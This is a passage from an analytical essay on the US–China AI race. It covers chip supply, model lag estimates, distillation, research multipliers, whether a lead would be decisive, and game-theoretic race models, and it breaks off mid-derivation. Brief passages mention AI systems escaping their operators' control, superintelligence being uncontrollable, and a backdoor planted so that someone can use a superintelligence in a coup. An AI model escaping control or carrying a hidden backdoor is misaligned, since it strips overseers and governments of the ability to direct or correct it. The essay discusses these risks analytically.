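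Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought about 480,000 H100-equivalents into China in 2025. If they bring in as much in 2026, then with Huawei's output, the compute inside China would reach about 3.3 million H100-equivalents by the end of that year. The world would have at least 45 million, so China's share would fall from 9% to about 7%.

Licensed imports could change this. If the nearly 900,000 chips that the Trump administration approved were all H200s, which are about as powerful as H100s, they would provide about as much processing power as Huawei's whole output for 2026. But a licence only permits a sale, and Forkast reports that deals for ten large Chinese companies, approved by Washington in May, stalled because Beijing had not cleared them. Nvidia's chief executive has put the company's share of the Chinese market at zero, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces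 for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. If all the licensed chips arrived this year, China's share would stay at about 9%.

Even then, China would need nearly 9 million more H100-equivalents in 2027 to get back to 13%, and Huawei would contribute less than 1 million of them if it relied on Chinese-made memory. Most of the rest would have to come from American technology, through licences, smuggling or rented data centres. The November rule on remote access threatens the use of rented data centres. A constant 13% was a reasonable assumption in April 2025, but it now better describes a case in which controls fail badly.

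If China had 7% of the world's compute and put 90% of it into one project, that project would have about 6% of the world's compute. An American company with 15–20% would have two and a half to three times as much. Anthropic's most optimistic figure for the United States is an elevenfold national advantage if Washington tightens its controls. Even then, if China merged its projects and the United States did not, China's project would be about a third the size of the leading American one.

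### Huawei's large systems and its shortage of memory

One objection to AI 2027's forecast is that it gives too little weight to what Huawei can do by linking weak chips together. Nvidia's standard system links 72 chips so closely that they work almost as one. Huawei's CloudMatrix links 384, and a system planned for late 2026 would link 8,192. The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* reports that the company wants to reach 100,000. If a thousand mediocre chips can do the work of a hundred good ones, comparing individual chips is a poor way to estimate the gap between the US and China.

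Epoch AI agrees that Huawei is most competitive in large systems. These systems help most with models that split their work among many specialised parts, which can sit on different chips. But Huawei can't connect every chip in such a large system to every other chip at full speed. Data crossing the system passes through shared links, which can become congested, and how often this happens depends on the software. Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips, it could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers.

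A simpler reply is that linking chips together does not produce more of them. Totals in H100-equivalents measure processing power rather than the number of chips, so they already include Huawei's large systems. McGuire calculates that even in his high case, Huawei could build fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems and about 600 of the larger ones by 2027, while Nvidia builds almost 300,000 comparable racks. The AI Futures Project adds that a CloudMatrix needs about twice as much silicon and memory as an Nvidia system of equal performance.

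The objection is stronger for running models than for training them. Generating text depends heavily on how fast a chip can read its memory. Huawei's best current chip, the Ascend 950DT, reads memory about as fast as the H100, although it has only half the processing power. Epoch AI estimates that the chips Huawei produces in 2028, using Chinese-made memory, will have about 1% of the total processing power of Nvidia's output that year but 3.2% of its total memory speed.

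DeepSeek's plans fit this pattern. According to TechNode (2026), it wants at least 160,000 of these Huawei chips for a data centre in Inner Mongolia to answer users' requests, and has no current plans to train models on them. Serving users on Huawei chips would free its Nvidia chips for research. That would help China somewhat more than the raw totals suggest, but the whole order is equivalent to only about 80,000 H100s.

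Memory is the tighter limit for now. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) shortly before the United States restricted sales in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects them to use it up this year. China's main producer, CXMT, is only beginning to mass-produce HBM. Of the 1.5 million chips Huawei will make in 2026, about 240,000 use Chinese HBM. Another 750,000 use a slower kind of memory, and Huawei sells them for the tasks that slower memory affects least.

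Smuggled memory would not close the gap either. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories supply to it, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would rise to about 11% of Nvidia's. Smuggling finished chips looks like a better use of the money, since they already include memory and have better processors.

### What matters only if takeoff comes in the 2030s

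China's chip factories will improve, and a scenario needs an estimate of when. China can't buy ASML's EUV machines, and Epoch AI does not expect Chinese versions to matter until after 2030. Until then SMIC, the country's leading chip manufacturer, can use older machines to make chips with about half as many transistors per square millimetre as TSMC's. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites reports that fewer than half of SMIC's chips work, compared with 90% of TSMC's at the same level of technology.

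SMIC is trying to make up for this with volume. It reportedly plans to process 100,000 advanced wafers a month within about two years and 500,000 by 2030. The AI Futures Project thinks China could be making significant amounts of its own chips by the early 2030s if American enforcement stays mediocre, but not until the late 2030s if the US also strictly restricts equipment and components. Either date is too late for a scenario with takeoff in 2027 or 2028.

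A shortage of memory severely limits Huawei's chip production today, but Chinese memory production could grow enormously by the end of the decade. In Epoch AI's optimistic case, Huawei would make 12–18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That is about equal to the world's entire stock in late 2025, but less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. As memory becomes less scarce, the weakness of Huawei's processors becomes the main limit.

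Huawei plans to stack two layers of circuits, a method it calls LogicFolding, in phone chips first and in AI chips from 2030. The method is attractive because much of the equipment for joining the layers lies outside American export controls, but large stacked chips are hard to make without defects. Epoch AI calculates that a process that makes half of its stacked phone chips correctly would get only about 1% of stacks right at the size of a large AI chip, before counting any failures in joining the layers. Nvidia also expects to stack its circuits by 2028, using denser layers than Huawei's.

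A takeoff in the 2030s would also give China more time to benefit from slower growth elsewhere. Europe 2031 forecasts that growth in world AI compute will fall from about 2.2 times a year now to 1.25 times by 2031, because ASML can't build machines fast enough. It also forecasts a rise in China's share to 15%, again measured in gigawatts. If Chinese chips stayed as inefficient as they are today, China's share of processing power would be only 6–7%.

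The last objection is that China has an advantage in energy. It builds power plants quickly, electricity in its western regions is cheap, and American developers already struggle to connect new data centres. The AI Futures Project replies that a country needs only enough electricity to run the chips it has. Dean expected AI in the United States to use about 50 gigawatts by the end of 2027, or around 3.5% of the country's generating capacity, and he thought the country could supply it.

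He may have been too optimistic about that. His forecast implies about 0.8 kilowatts per H100-equivalent for the world's stock at the end of 2025, but OpenAI was using about 1.1. If the same gap held everywhere in 2027, the United States would need a third more power than he expected. That could delay some data centres and shrink the American lead a little, even in an early takeoff.

Abundant electricity would not by itself put China ahead, because China is short of chips. Horinger, one of Huawei's largest sites, has only 7% of the compute of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Nvidia's latest chips do about two and a half times as much work per unit of electricity as Chinese chips. A data centre using Chinese chips would therefore have about 40%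 of the compute of one using Nvidia's with the same power supply. In the 2030s, if chips were no longer scarce, China could make up the difference by building two and a half times as much power capacity for each unit of compute.

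## Estimating the gap in models and research

Chinese companies have far less compute than their American rivals, but their best models are only months behind. A scenario needs a separate estimate of that lag, because modellers can't infer it from chip counts.

### How to measure a lag in months

The follower's lag is the time since the leader first reached the follower's current best score. Epoch AI calculates this lag for every day since 2023, using an index that combines many benchmarks into one number. It treats two models as equal if their scores are within one point of each other. In December 2025, the best Chinese models scored about 145. The last American leader at that level was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which OpenAI's o3 overtook in April 2025, so China was about eight months behind.

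Measured this way, the lag grows by one day each day until a Chinese company releases a better model, and then it drops. It was 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. It averaged seven months through 2025, with a minimum of four.

A lag is how long ago the leader could do what the follower can do now, whereas a lead is how long the follower will need to reach what the leader can do now. The two are equal only if the follower progresses as fast as the leader did. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points on Epoch AI's index. This is a rough guide to the national gap, because nearly all leading Chinese models have been open and the best American models are closed. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has gained about 14 points a year since late 2024, and at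 that pace eight points take about seven months. American companies evidently gained those eight points faster than usual, so if Chinese companies manage only the usual pace, a four-month lag corresponds to a seven-month lead.

### DeepSeek V4 as an example

In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing centre, evaluated DeepSeek's new V4 Pro. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model was about as good as American models that were two months old. CAISI (2026) found it level with OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months old.

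Both results can be accurate, because they come from different tests. On three sets of competition maths problems, DeepSeek V4 scored 96–97% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96–100%, so these tests barely distinguished them. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI had committed to its list of tests in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly.

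CAISI combines the tests by estimating an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task, using the values that best explain all the results. A model's chance of solving a task depends on its ability minus the task's difficulty, and an extra 400 points of ability multiplies its odds by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task were about 14 times better.

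CAISI's eight-month estimate compares public releases, but companies hold on to finished models for different lengths of time. If OpenAI had GPT-5 for two months before releasing it and DeepSeek had V4 for two weeks, the lag between their internal models would be nine and a half months. A forum comment, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, makes a similar correction for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, another Chinese model from that April. Kimi K2.6 matched an American model less than two months older, but Anthropic already had its much stronger Mythos model in February, and the comment puts the true gap at about six months. That estimate is rough because it depends on when a Chinese company would match Mythos. Still, the gap between internal models is the one that matters in a scenario like AI 2027, where the leader uses its best systems for its own research.

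China's lag can shrink or disappear when models are compared at similar cost. The only American model CAISI found that was about as cheap as DeepSeek V4 and not much worse was GPT-5.4 mini. Its ability score was 749, slightly below DeepSeek's, and DeepSeek V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. The comparison uses list prices, though, and a congressional investigation found that leading Chinese developers sell at a heavy loss with state support. A scenario in which thousands of AI copies do research needs to include the cost of running each copy as well as the capability of the best model.

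### Estimates from 2026

The lag seems to have shrunk a little by the summer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model, released in June, matched an American model from the previous December, and matched one from February on cyberattack skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, gives a lag of four to seven months on the same skills, down from six to ten for models released in 2025. GLM-5.2 did relatively well on short tasks but worse on a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours. Long tasks are closer to AI researchers' daily work, so the upper end of the four-to-seven-month range may be the better guide for a takeoff scenario.

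Moonshot's Kimi K3 then appeared to upset these estimates in July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten the top American models at one kind of coding, when officials had been taking comfort in a gap of six to 12 months. Moonshot published results for 35 benchmarks, and scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) counted 12 on which Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 19 on which it beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Kimi K3 did less well in the two governments' testing. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reported that it ranked third in the world on one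 general index in July but ninth by mid-September.

Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open models, put the lag at 4.4 months, based on the length of task that models can complete. Mozilla also calculated that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates held, open models would catch up within about a year. That extrapolation deserves little weight, because a follower can speed up by copying the leader but cannot overtake it that way.

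News reports often give the gap as a difference in scores, which is a poor substitute for a time lag. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford's AI Index put the best American and Chinese models only 2.7% apart, just before CAISI found a lag of eight months. In October, The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) cited an analyst's estimate of 3%, a record low, based on how DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored on the LiveBench benchmark. Later that month, a version of the same model scored 32 on an index from Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks models, while the top model scored 58.

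Artificial Analysis had just rebuilt its index so that 60% of it rests on tests with private questions or answers. The change widened the gap between the leader and Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from 3 points to 12. Companies can train for public tests, and *GLM-5.3*, an article in the newsletter Interconnects, describes many companies buying training data for the benchmarks on which they trail. But the new index also has more long scientific tasks, and Chinese models may be worse at those. Kimi K3.1 Pro came first on one of the nine tests, a set of tasks in a computer terminal.

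The most recent estimate with a clear method is for cyber skills. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares Z.ai's GLM-5.3, from August, with the leading closed models. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* treats this estimate as a measure of general ability and suggests that the gap could reach nine months, but doesn't show a calculation.

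| Estimate | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023–2025 | Chinese and American models, general ability | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, general ability | 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models | 6 in general, 4 on cyber |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Open and closed models, cyber | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Open and closed models, general ability | 4 on average |
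| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open and closed models, length of task | 4.4 |
| Barry, GLM-5.3 | Open and closed models, cyber | 6–7 |
| AI 2027 | Leading projects, through 2028 | 3–6 (assumed) |

AI 2027 assumes that China lags by three to six months. This range overlaps with most of these figures, but its lower end now looks too favourable to China, especially if American companies hold back their best models for longer. The assumption also rests partly on a merger of China's AI companies that has not happened. If compute alone determined the lag, the separate companies should be further behind than they are, so something else must be helping them.

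### How a follower catches up

The AI Futures Project expects research secrets to leak whatever governments do. A rival can learn a good deal from published papers, from the documents that accompany a new model and from talking to the model. Companies also hire each other's researchers and ask them what they know. A government could stop some of this by moving researchers to a guarded base without phones, but many would quit.

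Movement of staff helps China less than it helps American companies competing with each other. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that 87% of the Chinese-origin researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at one in 2025. But those who returned to China include the heads of Moonshot and of Tencent's AI research, and one person can carry home an idea that took a whole team to find. Chinese companies also buy specialised training data, some of it from American suppliers.

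Distillation means trying to copy a stronger model's abilities by training another model on its answers to a large number of questions. A company needs access to the stronger model to do this, but not to its weights or code. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, writes that major Chinese developers got access through proxy networks and fraudulent accounts, and that much of China's apparent progress depends on what they extracted. The FBI and two other agencies had made a similar accusation in September. Several of the Chinese companies deny it.

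These accusations come from one side of a rivalry, but some test results fit them. The White House science adviser accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's model, and The Decoder suggests that this might explain why Kimi K3 was so much weaker at writing cyber exploits than at other tasks. The public versions of American models have safeguards against such work, so a company copying their answers would get few good examples to learn from. Or Moonshot may simply have put less effort into cyber skills. Z.ai seems to have found a way around the problem. An American developer reported in September that Z.ai's newest open model could build exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted five months earlier. The House committees conclude that the usual assumption of a six-month gap no longer holds for cyber skills, although five months is not much shorter.

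If distillation is a large part of how Chinese companies keep up, blocking it should make their lag grow. Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation in October, and American companies increasingly hide their models' reasoning, which is the most useful part to copy. By late November the leading American model was 18 points ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro on Artificial Analysis' index, up from 12 a month earlier. That is weak evidence, because a single new model, Claude Fable 5.2, accounts for most of the increase, and Chinese companies were losing access to rented chips at the same time.

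Distillation also works only on models that outsiders can use. Once the leader keeps its best systems in-house, as OpenBrain does in AI 2027, a rival can copy only the weaker models that the leader sells. A scenario with both secrecy and a steady lag of a few months therefore needs another explanation for how the follower keeps up.

In AI 2027, the theft of Agent-2 moves the follower forward suddenly, because the thief gets the finished model without having to work out how to train it. Papers and distillation, by contrast, help the follower catch up gradually. The lag before the theft hardly matters, because a project that was 12 months behind ends up with the same model as one that was six months behind.

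The gain from stealing a model shrinks over time unless the thief can improve the model as fast as its owner. If China's project advances at 60% of the leader's speed, the lag grows back by 0.4 months every month and reaches two months after five months. AI 2027 has the same pattern, with China getting close but never catching up. The weights are also less useful to a project that lacks the chips to run many copies. The date of a theft is therefore an important choice in a scenario, since a theft just before takeoff could matter far more than one a year earlier.

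### Whether more researchers could make up for fewer chips

China has four times America's population and produces twice as many science and engineering doctorates. The AI Futures Project doubts that this gives China better AI research, because America recruits from the whole world, and because Western models from around the same time as DeepSeek's R1 offered better performance for their price. Even if China did gain a talent advantage of two to four times, the group argues, the extra researchers would soon be waiting for chips, because they need compute to test their ideas. In the group's takeoff model, a workforce 1,000 times larger, with every member as good as the best human researchers, speeds progress only 25-fold. On that scale, it argues, an advantage of two to four times "barely even registers".

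The 25-fold figure does not support that conclusion. The simplest rule with diminishing returns is that research speed equals workforce size raised to a constant power. For 1,000 times the workforce to give 25 times the speed, the exponent has to be ln 25 / ln 1,000, or about 0.47. Each further multiple of talent then adds less, but doubling it still gives 2^0.47, or 1.4 times the speed, and quadrupling it gives 1.9 times. A country whose research runs 1.4 times as fast as its rival's does in a year what takes the rival about 17 months.

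Other assumptions about the compute bottleneck give different answers:

| Assumption | Speed with 2× talent | Speed with 4× talent |
|---|---|---|
| Constant exponent of 0.47 | 1.4× | 1.9× |
| Better researchers account for a factor of 5 in the 25 | 1.2× | 1.4× |
| Exponent equals labour's share of OpenAI's spending | 1.1× | 1.2× |
| Bottleneck tightens as the workforce grows | 1.5× | 2.3× |

The second row adjusts for quality. The imaginary workforce is better as well as larger, so size alone cannot account for the whole 25-fold gain, and a constant exponent could be at most 0.47. If quality explained a factor of five, the exponent for workforce size would be 0.23.

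The third row uses another of the project's arguments, that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on labour. If a company divides its money between the two according to what each contributes to research, labour's exponent is one seventh. This is the best case for the claim that talent matters little, but one seventh is probably too low. Some of that compute may serve customers, which would make labour's share of the research budget higher.

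The last row supports the other side. A bottleneck usually gets worse as more people share the same chips, so the exponent should start high and fall. The row's figures come from a standard economic formula for two inputs that cannot easily replace each other (with an elasticity of substitution of 0.83), fitted to the same 25-fold gain. A tighter bottleneck at 1,000 times the workforce can therefore coexist with a looser one at twice the workforce. But Chinese companies may already be some way along that curve. Qian writes that compute shortages leave their researchers less free to try new ideas. Adding people achieves less when researchers are already queuing for chips.

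Compute still matters more than talent in most of these cases. Suppose that the exponent for talent is 0.47 and that doubling both researchers and chips doubles research speed, which makes the exponent for compute 0.53. An American project with three times the compute would then work 1.8 times as fast as an equally talented Chinese one. This lead would outweigh a twofold Chinese advantage in talent and roughly cancel a fourfold one. With only twice the compute, which is within the AI Futures Project's forecast for a merged Chinese project, the American project would work about 1.4 times as fast, and a twofold Chinese advantage in talent would nearly cancel its lead.

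The better reason to discount China's talent advantage is that it may not exist. Qian reports that DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025 and that Chinese labs pay about an eighth as much as American ones. Scientists with doctorates in other fields do not help until they move into AI, and retraining them would take longer than many of these scenarios last. A merger like the one in AI 2027 could bring China's best researchers together much sooner, and a writer who counts the merged project's combined chips should also count its combined researchers.

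## Deciding what a lead is worth

Most estimates for 2026 put Chinese models four to eight months behind American ones. A gap of that size would hardly matter in most industries, but it can decide how an AI scenario ends. This is because scenario writers expect AI to take over AI research, so that each month of a lead contains far more progress than it does today. People who agree about takeoff can still disagree about whether the extra progress gives a country power over its rivals.

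### From months to years of research

The research multiplier is how many times faster AI research advances with AI's help than it would with humans alone. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) imagine the same company with and without AI assistance. If it makes as much progress in one week with AI as it would in five weeks without it, the multiplier is 5. They count only progress from better algorithms and data, not from extra chips.

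Multiplying a lead by the research multiplier gives the gap in research progress, measured at today's pace. A three-month lead is a gap of three months at a multiplier of 1, 2.5 years at 10, and 12.5 years at 50. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain reaches a multiplier of 10 by mid-2027.

| Research multiplier | Milestone in Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast | Three months of lead | One week of lead |
|---|---|---|---|
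| 1 (today's pace) | – | 3 months | 1 week |
| 5 | AI matches the best human coder | 1.25 years | 5 weeks |
| 10 | – | 2.5 years | 10 weeks |
| 25 | AI matches the best human AI researcher | 6.25 years | 6 months |
| 50 | – | 12.5 years | 1 year |
| 250 | AI is vastly better than the best human AI researcher | 62.5 years | 5 years |

The gap in ability can grow while the gap in calendar time stays the same. Two cars that set off three seconds apart and accelerate identically will pass every lamp post three seconds apart, but the distance between them will keep growing. Likewise, a follower could reach each milestone three months after the leader and still fall further behind in what its models can do.

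Using the leader's current multiplier overstates the gap during a takeoff, because the leader was slower at the start of the three months. If its multiplier rose steadily from 10 to 50 over that time, the average would be 30 and the gap would be 7.5 years rather than 12.5.

In AI 2027's racing ending, for example, OpenBrain has AI as good as the best human researchers in August 2027 and AI vastly better than any of them in November. A Chinese project three months behind would then have only the equivalent of OpenBrain's August model. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median estimate is that humans alone would need 19 years to get from the August model to the November one, with an 80% interval of 2.3 to 380 years.

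Years of research are also an imperfect measure of ability, because discoveries get harder to make. Those 19 years would improve research skill by only twice the gap between a typical researcher at an AI company and the best one. A scenario is clearer if it describes what the leader's model can do that the follower's cannot.

The table assumes that the follower will speed up as the leader did. With fewer chips it might not, and then the calendar gap would grow too. If the leader were 2.5 years of research ahead, a follower stuck at a multiplier of 5 would need six months to reach the leader's current position. A follower with no help from AI would need 2.5 years.

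Nobody knows when multipliers of this size will arrive. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which updates the forecast behind AI 2027, predicts the full automation of coding about three to five years later than before. A major reason is that the group now expected smaller speedups before that point. If those speedups are small, a lead held before full automation is worth little more than its length in months.

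### If the follower can copy

A follower that can copy anything the leader did more than a month ago is never more than a month behind. At today's pace, that gap is one month of research, but at a multiplier of 50 it equals about four years of research at today's pace. To keep the gap under three months of today's research at that multiplier, the follower would have to copy each discovery in less than two days.

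A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* makes a similar point about spies and leaks. The commenter expects engineers to need about as long as they always have to reverse-engineer a rival's product and change their own factories, so copying would be practically irrelevant if the leader advances at 100 times the normal speed. That goes too far if the follower has good AI of its own, which could do much of the analysis. Stealing a finished model is faster still, but if the leader advances at 250 times the normal speed, a thief who was a week late would still be behind by about five years of research at the normal speed.

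A scenario writer can set the pace of research and the ease of copying separately. An article summarised by Observatorio Global UDLAP, at a Mexican university, combines these two factors with China's strategic choices to get eight possible "AI worlds". A fast takeoff with easy copying deserves its own branch, because the United States and China could both end up far ahead of everyone else but nearly level with each other.

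### From research to a decisive advantage

The usual argument is that the first country to build superintelligence will pull far ahead in research, turn the results into weapons or wealth, and leave its rival no time to respond. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, traces this argument through its supporters' writings.

The claim about research depends entirely on fast takeoff. Supporters expect any gap to keep growing once AI does most of the research, but it will shrink if research slows. If the follower stays three months behind, a fall in the multiplier from 50 to 2 would cut the gap from 12.5 years of research to six months. The leader might therefore hold an enormous advantage only briefly.

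Turning research into weapons takes factories, and a follower three months behind can start building equally good weapons three months later. In "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner imagines robot factories producing millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. He thinks growth could reach tens of percent a year, so that the leader's economy would dwarf the laggards' within a decade.

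Suppose two equal economies normally grow by 3% a year, and AI raises the leader's growth to 30%. If the follower never got the technology, the leader's economy would be ten times the size of the follower's after ten years. If the follower's growth also rose to 30% three months after the leader's, the leader's economy would be only 6% larger. Aschenbrenner's conclusion therefore requires either a follower that cannot catch up for years or much faster growth. If the leader's factories doubled their output every month, a three-month head start would give the leader about eight times the follower's output.

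Cyberattacks need no factories, so a leader could use them even if its lead were short. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by one of that scenario's writers, predicts that hacking will be among the first AI skills to matter in geopolitics. Amadori and colleagues mention a more ambitious cyberattack that completely disables a rival's ability to retaliate. That would need a much larger gap in ability, and so probably a fast takeoff.

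A leader might also come to dominate by growing. Countries that grow at the same exponential rate keep the same relative size. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers what would happen if growth kept accelerating because countries could turn output into more AI workers and robots. Its equation is Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is a country's initial output, t is time and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so a country twice as large grows twice as fast. If the larger country starts at 4% a year and the smaller at 2%, the larger one's output is six times the smaller one's after 20 years and 26 times after 24 years.

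This route also requires the leader to have more than half of world output, because smaller countries can trade with each other and grow as one bloc. The United States has about 25%, or more than half with its allies. The leader also has to stop others from copying its technology, which Forethought considers much harder. For example, American companies would compete to sell AI services to German factories, and the new robots would then be in Germany.

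Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for the research organisation RAND, finds that fast takeoff would be sufficient for economic dominance but not necessary. In Sytsma's model, a leader can be ahead both in the quality of its technology and in how widely it uses it. Both leads normally fade as the follower catches up. But wider use also produces data that improve the technology, and better technology encourages wider use. If chips are plentiful and investment responds quickly, the lead grows when

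β × ρ > λₓ × λ_z

Here β is how strongly wider use improves the technology, and ρ is how strongly better technology widens its use. The two λ terms are the rates at which the leads in technology and in use would fade on their own. A rate of 0.14 a year halves a lead in about five years. If both leads fade at that rate, they grow once β and ρ are each above 0.14. If copying halves the technology lead in 2.5 years, the product of β and ρ must be twice as large for the leads to grow.

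The model assumes AI that can do any human job and stays under control, so it does not describe today's economies. Without a fast takeoff, the follower would have more time to react. Sytsma finds that countermeasures work much better while the gap is small, and that they are more effective against this kind of divergence than against one driven by runaway AI research.

Even a leader with better weapons and a larger economy lacks a decisive advantage if its rival can still defend itself or retaliate. Fast takeoff matters because a government might build a new fleet of submarines in ten years but cannot in a few months. Nuclear weapons are the hardest problem for the argument that an AI lead would be decisive, since a country far behind in AI could still destroy its rival's cities. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers from Perry World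 House at the University of Pennsylvania, includes conflicting views on whether AGI would fundamentally change the nuclear balance. *AI 2027* assumes that the leader will gain a decisive advantage by default, and that its rivals must then choose between war, a deal and what amounts to surrender.

### What a better model cannot supply

Critics reply that better models make a country stronger only if it can put them to use in factories, power grids and armies. *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, says China accounts for 54% of the world's industrial robot installations and adds more electricity capacity each year than all other countries combined. Perry World House's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Governance and International Politics* (2025) reports a similar view from a conference panel, that the United States led in frontier models,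 compute and investment but lagged in adoption and public trust.

The country that invents a technology does not necessarily benefit most from it. CSET's *National Power After AI* gives the example of railways, which favoured countries rich in the raw materials for steel. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a marginal advantage in models would become military domination when minerals, engineers, logistics and alliances also matter. An American government that wanted to use its lead against China would also depend on suppliers in allied countries.

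The Cipher Brief's article also argues that AI improves continuously, with no single threshold that brings a decisive advantage. That is a good reply to comparisons between superintelligence and the first atomic bomb, which a country either had or didn't have. But the argument for a decisive advantage doesn't need a threshold, because one country's lead can keep growing while both improve smoothly.

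Slow adoption is a stronger objection, especially if takeoff is slow. A country that uses last year's model in every factory may well outproduce one that uses this year's model in a few laboratories. In a fast takeoff, AI might take over the work of adoption. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* argues that a system able to do any remote job could also operate a robot. But somebody would still have to build the robots, and China has the larger industrial base for that. A three-month lead could therefore be worth more to China than to the United States.

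*Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, takes a middle position. Its author, Jacob Stokes, argues that reaching AGI first would not automatically bring supremacy, because a country would have to turn it into economic growth, political influence and military strength. Il Quotidiano del Sud's *Se Cina vincesse corsa all'Ia?* (2026) lists five ways Stokes thinks AGI could shift the balance. Washington or Beijing could gain from faster growth and production, more influence over what the world reads and hears, or new military capabilities. Either could lose power if its systems escaped control, which would probably harm the other too. The fifth is a broader category of political consequences.

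Stokes recommends that the United States prepare to reverse-engineer or secretly acquire Chinese technology in case China develops AGI first. He warns that American intelligence agencies have not been organised for such work for decades. These preparations could help if AGI were followed by years of gradual progress. But if research sped up 50-fold, technology obtained through a six-month operation would be 25 years of research out of date. Stokes is writing about roughly human-level AI rather than superintelligence, so his doubts that supremacy would follow automatically do not fully answer Aschenbrenner.

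### The same lead under three doctrines

Amadori and colleagues sort experts' beliefs about AI into three doctrines. The table applies them to a three-month American lead just before AI takes over most AI research.

| Doctrine | Expected progress | Can people control superintelligence? | What the lead is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Very fast | Yes | Perhaps permanent supremacy |
| Extinction | Usually very fast | Not with the methods likely to exist in time | At most, some time for safety work |
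| Replacement | Usually slower, with limited effects | AI never becomes powerful enough to threaten humanity | A temporary commercial and military edge |

People who expect the leading country to dominate and people who fear extinction can agree that a three-month lead might amount to a decade of research. They disagree about who would benefit. If nobody can control the system, the country that builds it first is no better off than its rival. Bauschard uses this point against racing, arguing that if AI became powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances, there would be less reason to assume that the United States could still control it.

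Even a system that obeys its operators might not serve their country. Amadori and colleagues warn of "snap coups", in which whoever controls a superintelligence uses it against their own government. An engineer might do this by hiding a backdoor in the system.

Few experts fit neatly into one doctrine. Amadori and colleagues cite Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in their accounts of all three doctrines. Amodei has written about how a small lead could become a lasting one, and about AI transforming science and work without overturning the existing order. He has put the chance of catastrophe, including from deliberate misuse, at 10–25%.

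Governments can also disagree about what the same lead is worth. One that believes a lead brings dominance might take extreme measures to stop its rival from building advanced AI. If the rival expected AI to be an important but ordinary technology, it would see those measures as unprovoked aggression. A scenario therefore needs to specify what Washington and Beijing each believe the lead is worth, as well as what it turns out to be worth.

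## Working out how rivals behave under race pressure

After deciding how much each government values a lead, a writer works out what each would do, given what it expects of the other. Some researchers use game theory, putting a value on each outcome and looking for choices that neither side would want to change on its own. Others ask people to play the governments and companies, then watch what they do.

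### How much safety a leader can afford

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the model that much of the later work builds on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has an ability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

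A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is enmity. If e = 0, the team does not mind who wins safely, and if e = 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Now take two teams that know each other's ability, with the leader ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the rival can win only by choosing less than s − D, so victory would be worth just under s − D to it. Letting the leader win would be worth s(1 − e), which is the chance that the leader's AI is safe times the value of a rival's safe victory. The rival therefore undercuts the leader if

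s − D > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e

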